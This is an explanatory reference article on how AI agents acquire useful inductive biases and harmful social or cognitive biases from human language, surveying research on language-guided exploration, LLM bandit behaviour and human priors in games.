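# Useful and harmful human biases that AI agents acquire through language

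## What does "bias" mean for a learning agent, and how does language supply it?

In machine learning, "bias" often means any tendency, whether helpful or harmful, to favour some conclusions or choices before weighing the evidence at hand. In everyday speech, the word is a criticism. AI agents (systems that observe an environment, take actions in it and receive feedback) can have biases in either sense, and many now acquire both kinds from text that people have written.

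Suppose an agent that has learned from a large collection of human writing runs errands in a simulated hospital. When it finds the store room locked, it looks for a key, although nobody has mentioned one. When a member of staff asks how many boxes of gloves the ward will need, in a message that begins "Room 900 here", the agent gives a higher estimate than it would have for room 12. When it has to fetch the nurse, it walks past a man in uniform and stops at a woman. The agent has learned from the same text that keys open doors, that estimates lie close to the first number mentioned, and that nurses are women.

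Looking for the key depends on structural priors, which are assumptions about how the world is organised. The agent assumes that the key is a separate object that stays the same when it changes hands (objecthood), and that turning the key causes the door to open (causality). It also assumes that it can combine what it has learned about keys and about cupboards to deal with a cupboard key it has never come across (compositionality). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) attributes humans' fast learning in new surroundings to common-sense priors of this sort, and notes that language reflects some of them.

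The glove estimate shows a cognitive bias, a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard such as logic, probability theory or consistent choice. Here the standard is easy to apply, since a room number carries no information about gloves. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) traced errors like this to heuristics, rules of thumb that are useful most of the time. In one of their examples, people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. The rule has some validity, because farther objects do look less sharp within any one scene, but it makes people overestimate distances in poor visibility. Another heuristic they covered is adjustment from a starting number, or anchor. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) found that irrelevant numbers shifted the answers of all four small language models they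 tested.

By stopping at the woman, the agent shows social prejudice, an unjustified attitude or expectation about people based on their group membership. It could have looked at a name badge but relied on the person's sex instead.

All of these are biases in the neutral sense, but people ordinarily use the word only for the gloves and the nurse. Asking an engineer to "remove the bias" is therefore ambiguous. Removing every bias in the neutral sense would leave an agent unable to use a key or anything else it had learned about.

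### Why no learner can do without inductive bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. By bias he meant anything, apart from strict agreement with the examples, that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition in their work on how a system might select its biases. Bias in this sense is now usually called inductive bias.

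A short sequence shows why the examples are never enough. After 2, 4, 8, a learner that doubles will predict 16. A learner that adds 2, then 4, then 6 will predict 14, and one that adds 2 and 4 by turns will predict 10. Each rule fits the three numbers perfectly. There is in fact no end to such rules, because the formula

aₙ = n² − n + 2 + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

gives 2, 4, 8 whatever value c has: the last term is zero at the first three places. At the fourth place the formula gives 14 + 6c, which can be any number at all. With c = 1/3 it even agrees with doubling on 16, and the two part company only at the fifth place, with 30 against 32. More data would eliminate some of these formulas, but the same trick works after any finite number of terms. A learner with no preference among the rules could repeat the numbers it had seen and would have no grounds for a fourth.

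The no-free-lunch theorem, described in the textbook section *7.6 Limitations*, implies that no method can prefer the right rules in general. Given any training set and any two predictors that give definite answers, each predictor does better than the other on unseen examples for the same number of functions that fit the training data. For example, suppose the data settle everything except two yes-or-no questions, leaving four possible worlds. A predictor that answers "yes" to both gets two right in one world, one right in two worlds and none right in the last, an average of one. Every other pair of answers also averages one.

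The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including those where nothing learned yesterday holds today. There is no reason to think the actual world is a random draw from these, and an inductive bias is useful when it matches regularities in the actual world. The LessWrong Wiki's *Inductive bias* entry, from a forum concerned with human reasoning, gives the example of expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. This takes a bias because it is logically possible that the laws of physics will stop working tonight, and the entry calls this sort of bias "not a bad thing".

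A learner's inductive bias comes partly from its design and training procedure, and partly from what it learned earlier. Language contributes through this earlier learning. A system that has read a great deal of human writing has seen many more doublings than cubic formulas, so it will most likely continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, even though the three numbers alone are no reason to choose 16.

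### Learning from reward

Most agents in this field are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour leads to reward. At each step it observes the state of its environment (where it stands, whether a door is locked), chooses an action (pick up, turn, walk left) and receives a reward, a number that may well be zero. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected discounted sum of future rewards, Σ γᵏ rₖ₊₁, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

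The agent has to find out which actions lead to rewards before it can repeat them. Exploration means taking actions in order to learn about the environment, and it takes very many attempts when rewards are rare. Suppose the hospital agent has six possible actions, and only one sequence of ten actions opens the store room. An agent that acts at random will hit on that sequence about once in 60 million attempts. Real tasks are usually easier because they can be solved in several ways, but Luketina and colleagues reported in 2019 that reinforcement-learning methods needed millions or billions of interactions and often failed on tasks only slightly different from the ones in training. They attributed this to learning from scratch, where the agent has to learn everything from its own actions and rewards. An agent that already connects keys with doors can skip most of the 60 million attempts.

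### Learning from text

A language model takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It can write by repeatedly drawing from these probabilities. The large models behind current products have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. This alone teaches the model something about the world. In an example from Luketina and colleagues, a good model will treat "get the green apple from the tree behind the house" as more probable than the same sentence with "apple" and "tree" swapped. To do so, the model must somehow capture the fact that apples hang on trees. Pretraining also pushes the model to learn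 any other regularity that helps predict the next word, such as that "she" is likely to appear after a sentence about a nurse.

Fine-tuning is later training that adjusts the pretrained model for use. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate responses that people have written to sample requests (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*).

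In training on human feedback, the model learns from people's judgements of answers instead of from examples. In the common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its score is used as the reward for reinforcement learning. Human judgement therefore gets into the model both through what people wrote and through what they approved of.

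### Three routes from text to agent

Text can shape an agent that never reads a word. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, trained agents to uncover hidden patterns of red tiles on a grid of four by four, with a reward for each red tile and a penalty for each white one. Beforehand, people had described the patterns in their own words, often with ideas such as lines, shapes and letters. A language model turned each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. During training the agent had an extra prediction task: while choosing its next tile, it also had to guess the embedding for the pattern underneath. The quantity that training reduced was

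loss = L_PPO + c · L_task

where L_PPO is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss (PPO is a widely used algorithm), L_task is the squared error of the agent's guess, and c sets how much the guess matters. Since one network produces both the action and the guess, whatever helps it predict the descriptions is also available when it chooses tiles. Kumar and colleagues call language a repository of human inductive biases, and the extra task is their way of drawing on it.

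Language can also supply bias through goals and rewards. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that starts in the kitchen of a large house and has to make an omelette. When rewards are rare, a common remedy is to give the agent a bonus for reaching states it has not seen before, but in this house the bonus leads it to explore every room when it should stay and use the stove. The paper's method attaches short descriptions to states, so that two kitchens with appliances of different colours can count as the same sort of place. The agent then maximises r + λrⁱ, the task's own reward plus a weighted exploration reward that depends on the descriptions. In one version, a teacher network sets goals in words, such as going to the red door. In another, the agent gets a bonus whenever it reaches a state whose description is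 new to it. The game supplied the descriptions, which were all true, though many were of no use for the task.

Language supplies bias most directly when the pretrained model chooses the actions. In 2019, Luketina and colleagues imagined a version of this, in which an agent would consult a language model that completed "to open the door, I need to..." with turning the handle. In a language-model agent, the model is the policy. It receives observations as text, or in a form it can process alongside text, and outputs ordinary sentences or commands that a program carries out, such as searching the web or moving north. Zhang and colleagues formally distinguish training such an agent from earlier fine-tuning on human preferences, which treats each answer as a single-step episode with one prompt, one response and one score. An agent acts over many steps and sees only part of its environment's state,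 and its actions change what it will see next, so its training has to maximise reward over the whole sequence.

These routes differ considerably in how much bias they can pass to the agent. Descriptions of red tiles and messages about doors and keys are unlikely to convey opinions about nurses. When the pretrained model is itself the policy, anything it learned from its training text can affect what the agent does, including biases involving keys, room numbers and nurses.

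*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also classifies these systems by the language model's role: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker or generator. Reward designers belong to the route through goals and rewards, and decision-makers come closest to the model as policy. The other two roles fit less neatly. *MIRA* (2026) presents an agent that learns with limited guidance from a language model, and describes the use of language models to help a separate learning agent as a growing line of research.

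Most agents that people can buy or download use a language model as the policy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, including chat assistants with tools, browser agents and platforms for automating office work. Almost all of them rely on models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The index covers only general-purpose products, so it leaves out warehouse robots and laboratory experiments, where the other routes may be more common. Staufer and colleagues warn that this shared dependence creates single points of failure, where an outage or safety lapse could affect many products at once. They did not test the agents for bias, but a bias in one of these model families could spread in the same way.

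This raises two questions, which the rest of this reference covers. The first is whether the groups can be separated. The hospital agent learned its assumptions about keys and nurses from the same text, and quite possibly through the same training objective, so further training may not be able to remove one and leave the other intact.

The other question is who decides which biases an agent should learn, since probability theory does not settle this. Tversky and Kahneman fault people who hear of a shy, tidy man and assume he is a librarian without considering that farmers are far more numerous. By that standard, an agent looking for a nurse should take into account that most nurses are women, but doing so is uncomfortably close to the habit described above as prejudice.

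## Do language priors help agents explore?

Separating useful biases from harmful ones is only worthwhile if the useful ones help agents substantially. Exploration is a good test of this because an agent with the right assumptions should need fewer attempts, and attempts are easy to count. In most experiments, language has reduced the number of attempts needed. But it has also misled some agents, and language models that explore on their own often settle on an option too early.

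### Paying an agent for novelty

The hospital agent's search for a way into the store room is a task with sparse rewards: almost every attempt ends in zero, so the agent cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless failure. A novelty bonus, the extra reward for unfamiliar states mentioned earlier, gives it something to go on. The simplest kind depends on a count of visits:

bonus(s) = 1/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, including the current visit. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 1/2 and the hundredth 1/10, so the agent keeps moving to states it has visited less often.

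Counting visits to states works only if states repeat, which they rarely do in large environments. As Mu and colleagues explain, a popular substitute is random network distillation. One network learns to predict the output of a second network, whose random parameters never change, and the prediction error becomes the bonus. The error is small for states like those the first network has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

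With either method, a trivial difference can count as novelty. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example of an agent that finds a television showing random static. Every frame is a new image, so the agent could watch forever, even though a person would caption every frame "a TV with no signal".

Suppose the hospital agent has watched 99 frames of static on the television in the day room. If it counts images, the next frame is a new image and earns a bonus of 1. Its first sight of the corridor outside would also earn 1, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to leave. If it counts descriptions, the next frame is its hundredth visit to "a television with no signal" and earns 1/√100 = 0.1, while "a corridor with six doors" still earns 1, ten times as much.

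Descriptions can also be too coarse. If every cupboard on the ward is described as "a cupboard", the agent gets a smaller bonus each time it opens another one, even though the key may be in the last. Counting descriptions helps only if people's words distinguish the things that matter for the task.

### What the words contribute

Mu and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks with sparse rewards, from two families of simple games. In MiniGrid, an agent moves around a grid of rooms and might have to find a hidden key to reach a ball in a locked room. MiniHack is based on the dungeon game NetHack. In one of its harder tasks, the agent has to find a wand, pick it up, choose to zap it, and then aim it at a minotaur.

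Their two methods, the teacher that sets goals in words and the bonus for new descriptions, adapt existing exploration algorithms. In AMIGo, the teacher earns a reward if its student needs more than a certain number of steps to reach the goal, and pays a penalty if the student gets there sooner or never. The threshold rises as the student improves, so the goals get harder. The original goals were grid coordinates instead of descriptions. The other algorithm, NovelD, pays the agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one:

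bonus = max(novelty now − α · novelty one step earlier, 0)

where α is a constant, and the agent collects the bonus only on its first visit to a state in each episode. The language version adds the same quantity calculated from descriptions.

Averaged over the tasks, the language versions of AMIGo and NovelD scored 47% and 85% higher than the originals, respectively. The advantage tended to grow with the size of the environment, since a bigger dungeon has many more states but few new messages. One exception was the medium version of the wand task, where the original AMIGo did better, though it learned nothing on the hard version.

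MiniGrid had 652 possible messages, but a typical task needed only 6 to 12. An agent that received a fixed reward for every message failed to learn, so the messages helped only when combined with a measure of novelty or difficulty.

Mu and colleagues then replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" might become 1 and "go to the blue door" 2. The numbers grouped states exactly as the messages had, but the agent could no longer tell that two messages had words in common. NovelD did about as well with numbers as with words. AMIGo scored 32% higher with words, perhaps because they let its teacher, which has to choose among goals, apply what it learned about one door to another. Most of the benefit therefore came from the grouping. Human assumptions still play a role, because people wrote the game's messages and so decided which states would share one.

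Tam and colleagues tested the grouping itself in two simulated 3D worlds. In Playroom, a house full of toys and furniture, the agent had to lift an object, put one on a bed or tray, or find a particular toy. In City, it only had to explore a 270-by-270-metre district. The captions affected only the novelty bonus used in training, and the agent chose its actions from images and a short instruction.

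In one experiment, an extra network learned to caption what the agent saw, and the agent earned a bonus whenever the network did badly. For comparison, the researchers reassigned the captions to scenes with similar random visual features, regardless of content, while keeping each caption about as common as before. Agents with these scrambled captions learned to lift objects faster than agents with a purely visual bonus, but they failed at putting and finding. Agents with the true captions did better. Breaking the links between words had hurt Mu and colleagues' agents fairly little, whereas breaking the link between captions and scenes hurt these agents badly, so the benefit came mainly from people's habit of describing certain situations alike.

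Few environments come with captions, so Tam and colleagues also tried image encoders trained on captioned photographs, which need no captions from the game. These encoders give similar embeddings to images that people would describe similarly. Bonuses based on captions or encoders improved sample efficiency (how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience) by 50–70% on lifting and putting and by 18–38% on finding. In City, agents with captions covered up to three times as much area as the visual baseline, and agents with the encoder covered twice as much as the baseline. An encoder trained only to classify single objects in photographs helped with lifting and putting but made exploration worse when the agent had to search a cluttered house.

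### From descriptions to goals

A novelty bonus rewards the agent only after it has reached a new situation. Language can also describe situations the agent has never been in, as Colas, Karch and colleagues had already shown in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020). Their agent moved a hand around a flat world with three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cacti and sofas. It received no outside reward. After each episode, a program acting as a caregiver described what the agent had achieved, and the agent used the descriptions as future goals.

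The agent also made up its own goals. After hearing "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treated "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it turned "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", even though the caregiver never mentioned growing plants. Before it began imagining goals, the agent brought food and water to plants equally often, as it did for animals. Afterwards it gradually brought plants more water, which is what they need in this world. Agents with imagination succeeded on 76% of the goals that the caregiver never described, compared with 51% for agents without it.

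More than half of the imagined goals were impossible, and the agent tried, for example, to feed furniture. This seems to have done little harm, since a version that imagined only achievable goals generalised no better. However, performance on the undescribed goals did not improve when the agent used random strings of words, or when it imagined a larger share of impossible goals. Recombining words helped only the agent that processed each object separately, using the same small network for all of them. An agent whose network took in the whole scene at once scored 15% with imagination and 17% without.

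An agent that swaps words around has no way of knowing that trees grow and lamps do not, but a pretrained language model has read about both. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) had a model propose the goals. At each step, a program described the agent's surroundings to the model and asked what to do. The agent received a reward if a description of what it then did was close enough to a suggestion:

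reward = similarity(description, goal) if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

Similarity is measured between embeddings, so "chop tree" could earn a reward for the suggestion "cut down the tree". The agent could collect each goal's reward only once per episode.

The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight zombies. Agents that followed the model's suggestions unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents with novelty bonuses unlocked fewer than three, and an agent whose suggestions came from the game's own list of sensible goals unlocked nine. One of the novelty agents got exact rewards for every goal that could be put into words, including drinking a tree. It lacked only the common sense to ignore silly goals, so its low score suggests that common sense, and not just the use of words, produced much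 of the gain. But Du and colleagues had added actions such as "eat zombie" to the game, so there were more silly goals to rule out than in the original.

About 65% of the model's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 14% did not fit the agent's situation, 16% defied common sense and 5% were impossible in the game. Goals that defied common sense made up 32% of those for which the agent earned a reward. Omissions could do more lasting damage than bad suggestions, because an agent that depends on suggestions may never learn a skill the model leaves out. For example, the model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, a key skill in Crafter.

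Du and colleagues also tested a simulated robot that had to tidy misplaced objects in four rooms. The language model judged whether each object belonged in each place, and the correct answers came from a survey of people. The model recognised wrong places at least 87% of the time but right ones only 50–88% of the time. Its guidance improved exploration in three of the four rooms, most in the two where it was best at recognising right places. Some answers counted as errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. Because the aim of such a task is to follow human convention, a human bias is almost certain to help if the model has learned it correctly.

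### Using advice that may be wrong

More recent methods tend to assume that a language model's advice will sometimes be wrong, and limit the damage from bad advice. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) adds the model's hints to what the agent observes, so the agent can learn to follow or ignore them. Methods that let the model control actions or rewards, by contrast, need it to be consistently right. The paper reports significantly faster learning.

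A robot whose rewards come from a language model may stay where the rewards are high and never finish the task, according to *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The model's guidance is more reliable for broader decisions, so the paper's method uses it for choices such as which part of the task to attempt and how to approach an object.

Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, check the advice by planning. Their agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, and uses it to try out sequences of actions before committing to one. A small language model influences only the first action in each imagined sequence:

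P(a) = (1 − α) · P_world(a) + α · P_language(a)

with α = 0.5 in training. Suppose the agent's own network gives "unlock the chest" a probability of 0.1 and the language model gives it 0.7. The search then starts from 0.4 and gives the action a serious trial. If the imagined results are poor, the agent can still do something else. Training also adjusts the language model, using the world model's estimates of how well its suggestions turned out.

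Xiong and colleagues compared this agent with the same planner without a language model on four text adventure games. In two games with few rewards, the agent with the language model reached high scores substantially earlier. In *Zork1*, a long dungeon game, it finished with a higher score. In *Detective*, the plain planner led early on, but the combined agent later overtook it. When the language model chose actions by itself in *Detective*, its score stayed low. Its predictions of what a player would plausibly do were a useful starting point for planning but a poor policy on their own.

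*Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model more influence when the model is more certain, because language models can be overconfident. The method reached 99.17% accuracy, an improvement of 9% on earlier models, which must already have been at around 90% and so had little room to improve. Part of the result is also due to a conventional route-finding algorithm, whose solutions were used to train the language model, so not all of the model's advice came from human text.

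Recent gains are real but hard to summarize in one number, because the papers use different tasks, measures and baselines. The gains also come from a limited range of environments. *LaGO* (2026) notes that methods that start from a language model's preferences over actions still mostly need those actions to be text or choices from a short menu. Du and colleagues had likewise expected language priors to help little with fine movements, which people rarely put into words.

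### When the language model explores by itself

A language-model agent has no separate learner to correct the model's advice. To test how such an agent explores, researchers usually use a multi-armed bandit, a game named after slot machines. The player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the reward from the arm it chose. It has to try enough arms to find the best one without wasting too many turns on the others.

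*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used a five-armed bandit in which the best arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. It included a greedy algorithm that tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average so far. In about 35% of games, the best arm gives no reward on its first try (probability 0.4) and at least one of the other four does (probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87). The algorithm then never tries the best arm again, because that arm's average stays at zero while some other arm's average is always above zero.

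Similarly, GPT-4 with a basic prompt stopped choosing the best arm early on in over 60% of games and never went back to it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried many prompts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only with one prompt, which gave it a hint to explore, room to reason step by step, and a table of average rewards computed by another program. The same prompt failed without the table.

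Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, investigated why Google's Gemma 2 models explore too little. In a bandit task with ten arms and 50 turns, the two larger models tried only 65% of the arms on average, even when they reasoned first. The smallest model mostly repeated whichever action appeared most often in its history, regardless of reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue the patterns already in a text.

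Even when the largest model worked out the right choice, it usually didn't make it. The researchers asked it to apply a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's average for having been tried less often. The model's reasoning identified the right arm 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. Making the agent try every arm at the start brought it close to the standard algorithm's performance. Further training with rewards also helped, especially with an extra point for each untried action the agent took, which raised the share of actions explored from 50% to 70%.

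Results from newer models are more mixed. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, by answering with a single letter. When both planets gave rewards equally often, the models nearly always started with X. At the least random setting, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90–97% of games, which didn't reduce their rewards because the planets were equally good. When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models' rewards were close to the maximum. But X was also the planet they tended to start with, and the experiment did not test the case in which Y was better.

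Those models had no chance to reason, and reasoning makes a large difference in some tasks. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, gave people and models four buttons, one of which lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players pressed buttons to gather evidence and then named the odd one out. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both succeeded in about 61% of games, while a perfect player would have succeeded in 68%. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did. But every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press, and reasoning helped much less with that. The best strategy in this game is to keep testing the button that seems most likely to be the odd one out, so exploring too little does not fully explain the models' poor choices.

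In most of these games the options' names meant nothing, so knowledge from human text could not help. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) changed only the names. In one version, the model recommended clothes to a user whose tastes and climate it knew. The three options had average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They were labelled with random strings, with items whose suitability matched the rewards, or with the same items but with the best and worst swapped. The table shows the reward each model missed as a share of the most it could have missed, so 0 means it always chose the best option and 1 means it always chose the worst.

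| Model | Random labels | Helpful labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

A standard bandit algorithm, which cannot read labels, scores 0.15. Common knowledge about clothes helped all three models beat it when the labels were right, but made them do far worse than it when the labels were wrong. Rewards in this version had no random variation, so trying each option once would have revealed the best one. Gemini mostly resisted misleading labels in simpler versions, such as when the labels were just cheerful or unpleasant adjectives. Austin and colleagues ran each version only ten times, and they think larger reasoning models may be less susceptible, though not immune.

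The models explored considerably more when the average rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75), even though the differences between options were the same as before. Austin and colleagues attribute this to the way people usually write about rewards, where a negative number means something has gone wrong.

The researchers also added a warning to the prompt that the labels might be misleading. The warning usually reduced losses when the labels were wrong and increased them when the labels were right, so a designer deciding whether to include it would need to know beforehand which kind of labels the agent would encounter.

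## Which structural assumptions does language pass on, and do they help agents learn?

The labels in the clothing game carried specific knowledge about what suits which climate, and agents that trusted the labels did badly when the labels were wrong. Structural priors are more general. An agent that expects objects to last, events to have causes and parts to be reusable can apply those expectations in a game where it recognises nothing, provided the game works that way.

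### Objects, causes and parts

Objecthood is the assumption that the world contains separate things that hold together as they move and still exist when hidden. It lets an agent apply what it learned about a thing in one place to the same thing in another. If the hospital agent sees a porter put the key in a drawer, it can look in the drawer an hour later and expect the key to open the same door as before. The assumption fails for things without stable boundaries. For example, when two puddles of disinfectant run together, there is no fact about which one is left.

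Causality is the assumption that some events bring about others, so that changing a cause changes its effect, while changing something that merely accompanies the cause does not. Suppose a desk lamp is always on when the store room is open, because the same clerk sees to both. Then P(open | lamp on) is high, but

P(open | do(lamp on)) = P(open)

where do(lamp on) means that the agent switches on the lamp itself. An agent that separates the two can predict the result of an action it has never seen anyone take. The assumption misleads an agent when there is no cause to find. If someone inside happens to open the door just as the agent waves, the agent may go on waving at doors.

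Compositionality is the assumption that wholes are made of reusable parts, and that what a whole does depends on its parts and how they fit together. An agent that separately learns 10 actions and 20 objects can attempt 200 combinations after learning only 30 things. The assumption fails when the parts affect each other, as with two medicines that are safe on their own but can be dangerous together.

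People seem to have some of these assumptions before they can talk. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on solving abstract puzzles by computer, summarises the psychologists Spelke and Kinzler's theory of core knowledge, in which human thinking builds on a few systems that emerge early in life and deal with objects, actions, numbers and space. So children probably do not learn from language that the world is made up of objects. But people take this for granted in almost everything they write, so a machine that starts without the assumption can pick it up from text.

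### What the assumptions are worth

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on such assumptions by hiding the visual cues that support them. In their game, a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, takes a key and reaches a door. They redrew the graphics in several ways without changing the layout, reward or shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and told them nothing about the goal. In another version, they kept the original graphics but made the ladders require an unusual sequence of key presses.

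| What the players had to do without | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that work as expected | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Recognisable objects (plain blocks instead) | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| A visible difference between platforms, ladders and empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Truthful pictures (coins for spikes, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
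| A visible difference between platforms, ladders and empty space, plus any likeness between one platform or ladder and another | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Any sign of which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

To hide which blocks were objects, the researchers covered every space on the platforms with coloured blocks, most of them dummies.

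Players who recognise a key know what to do first. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. When all the visual cues were removed, players wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as that distinct things are worth investigating and that similar things behave similarly, matter even more than knowing what a key is for. The total times exaggerate the difference, because they count the effect of hiding what the objects were in both versions. Showing the objects as plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and adding dummy blocks to hide which blocks were objects added another 3.4 minutes.

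To check whether the redrawn games were just harder to see, the researchers also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on smaller versions. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what they were for made no significant difference to the agent, because it had never had those assumptions. It needed about 4 million actions for a game that people finished in 3,000. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the agent's convolutional network, which treats similar-looking patches of an image alike and so has one of the human assumptions built in.

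The same assumptions can make people miss rewards. In another game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did, because it found rewards hidden in the empty space.

Agents that get help from pretrained models depend on appearances in a similar way. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes an agent that trains repeatedly on its stored experiences, with priority set by a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. When the researchers changed only the pictures this model saw, for example by drawing keys as lava, the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often, even though its own view and the rules stayed the same. Replacing the pictures with abstract patterns also hurt its performance.

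Names can affect how well an agent learns as much as pictures can. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), the Pinductor method uses a language model to build a world model from an agent's observations. Its average rewards fell when uninformative labels replaced the names of objects and environments. A rival method also learns from records of the environment's hidden state. Its rewards fell less and sometimes rose, possibly because the original names had been misleading. With ten runs per environment, some of these changes may be noise. Even without the informative names, the output of 48 of 50 Pinductor runs mentioned MiniGrid, so the language model may have recognised a familiar game and recalled how it works.

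### Passing on a human sense of pattern

Dubey and colleagues kept people from relying on their assumptions. Kumar and colleagues tried to give agents such assumptions by having them guess the embedding of a pattern's description while uncovering its red tiles. To test whether this made the agents more human-like, the researchers needed some boards that matched people's expectations and others that did not.

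A four-by-four grid of tiles in two colours has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible boards. The researchers showed each participant a board with one tile covered and asked which colour would make the board follow a very simple rule. The next participant saw the resulting board with a different tile covered. The researchers ran 100 such chains, and each went through all 16 tiles 15 times, for a total of 24,000 answers from 272 people. This method, Gibbs sampling, draws whole boards from people's expectations by asking about one tile at a time. Boards that people find likely come up often, and the researchers kept the 500 most frequent.

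For comparison, they trained a small neural network to fill in covered tiles on the human boards, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then had the network repeat the participants' procedure, starting from random boards. This produced machine boards with similar statistics but colours that no person had chosen. The machine boards averaged 7.4 red tiles, against 8.4 on the human boards (p = 0.12). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were involved, so a small p-value is evidence of a real difference.

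At the start of each game, one red tile was showing. The agent earned 1 point for a red tile and 5 for the last one, and lost 1 for a white tile and 2 for choosing a tile again. Since some boards are harder than others, the researchers scored performance as

z = (w − μ)/σ

where w is the number of white tiles uncovered, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of w over 1,000 games by a simple rule that picks random neighbours of known red tiles. If the rule uncovers 4 white tiles on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, a player who uncovers only 1 scores −2. Lower is better.

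The researchers trained 15 agents in each condition, always on human boards, and tested them on unseen boards of both kinds. Fifty people also played. The conditions differed in what the agents had to predict in addition to choosing tiles.

| Player | Better on which boards? | p |
|---|---|---|
| People | Human | < 0.0001 |
| Agent with no extra prediction | Machine | < 0.0001 |
| Agent predicting the board itself | No clear difference | 0.252 |
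| Agent predicting literal descriptions | Machine | 0.0016 |
| Agent predicting people's descriptions | Human | < 0.0001 |
| Agent predicting programs without learned routines | No clear difference | 0.11 |
| Agent predicting programs with learned routines | Human | < 0.0001 |

The agent with no extra prediction did better on machine boards than on human ones, even though it had trained only on human boards. The agent that learned from people's descriptions showed the reverse pattern. It did better than the first agent on human boards (p < 0.0001) and worse on machine boards (p = 0.021).

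A program wrote the literal descriptions, which listed the row and column of every red tile. They described each board completely, but they improved play on both kinds of board and did not make the agent more human-like. People's descriptions were shorter on average because they used concepts such as "U shape" instead of listing tiles. Their descriptions therefore seem to be useful because of the concepts people chose.

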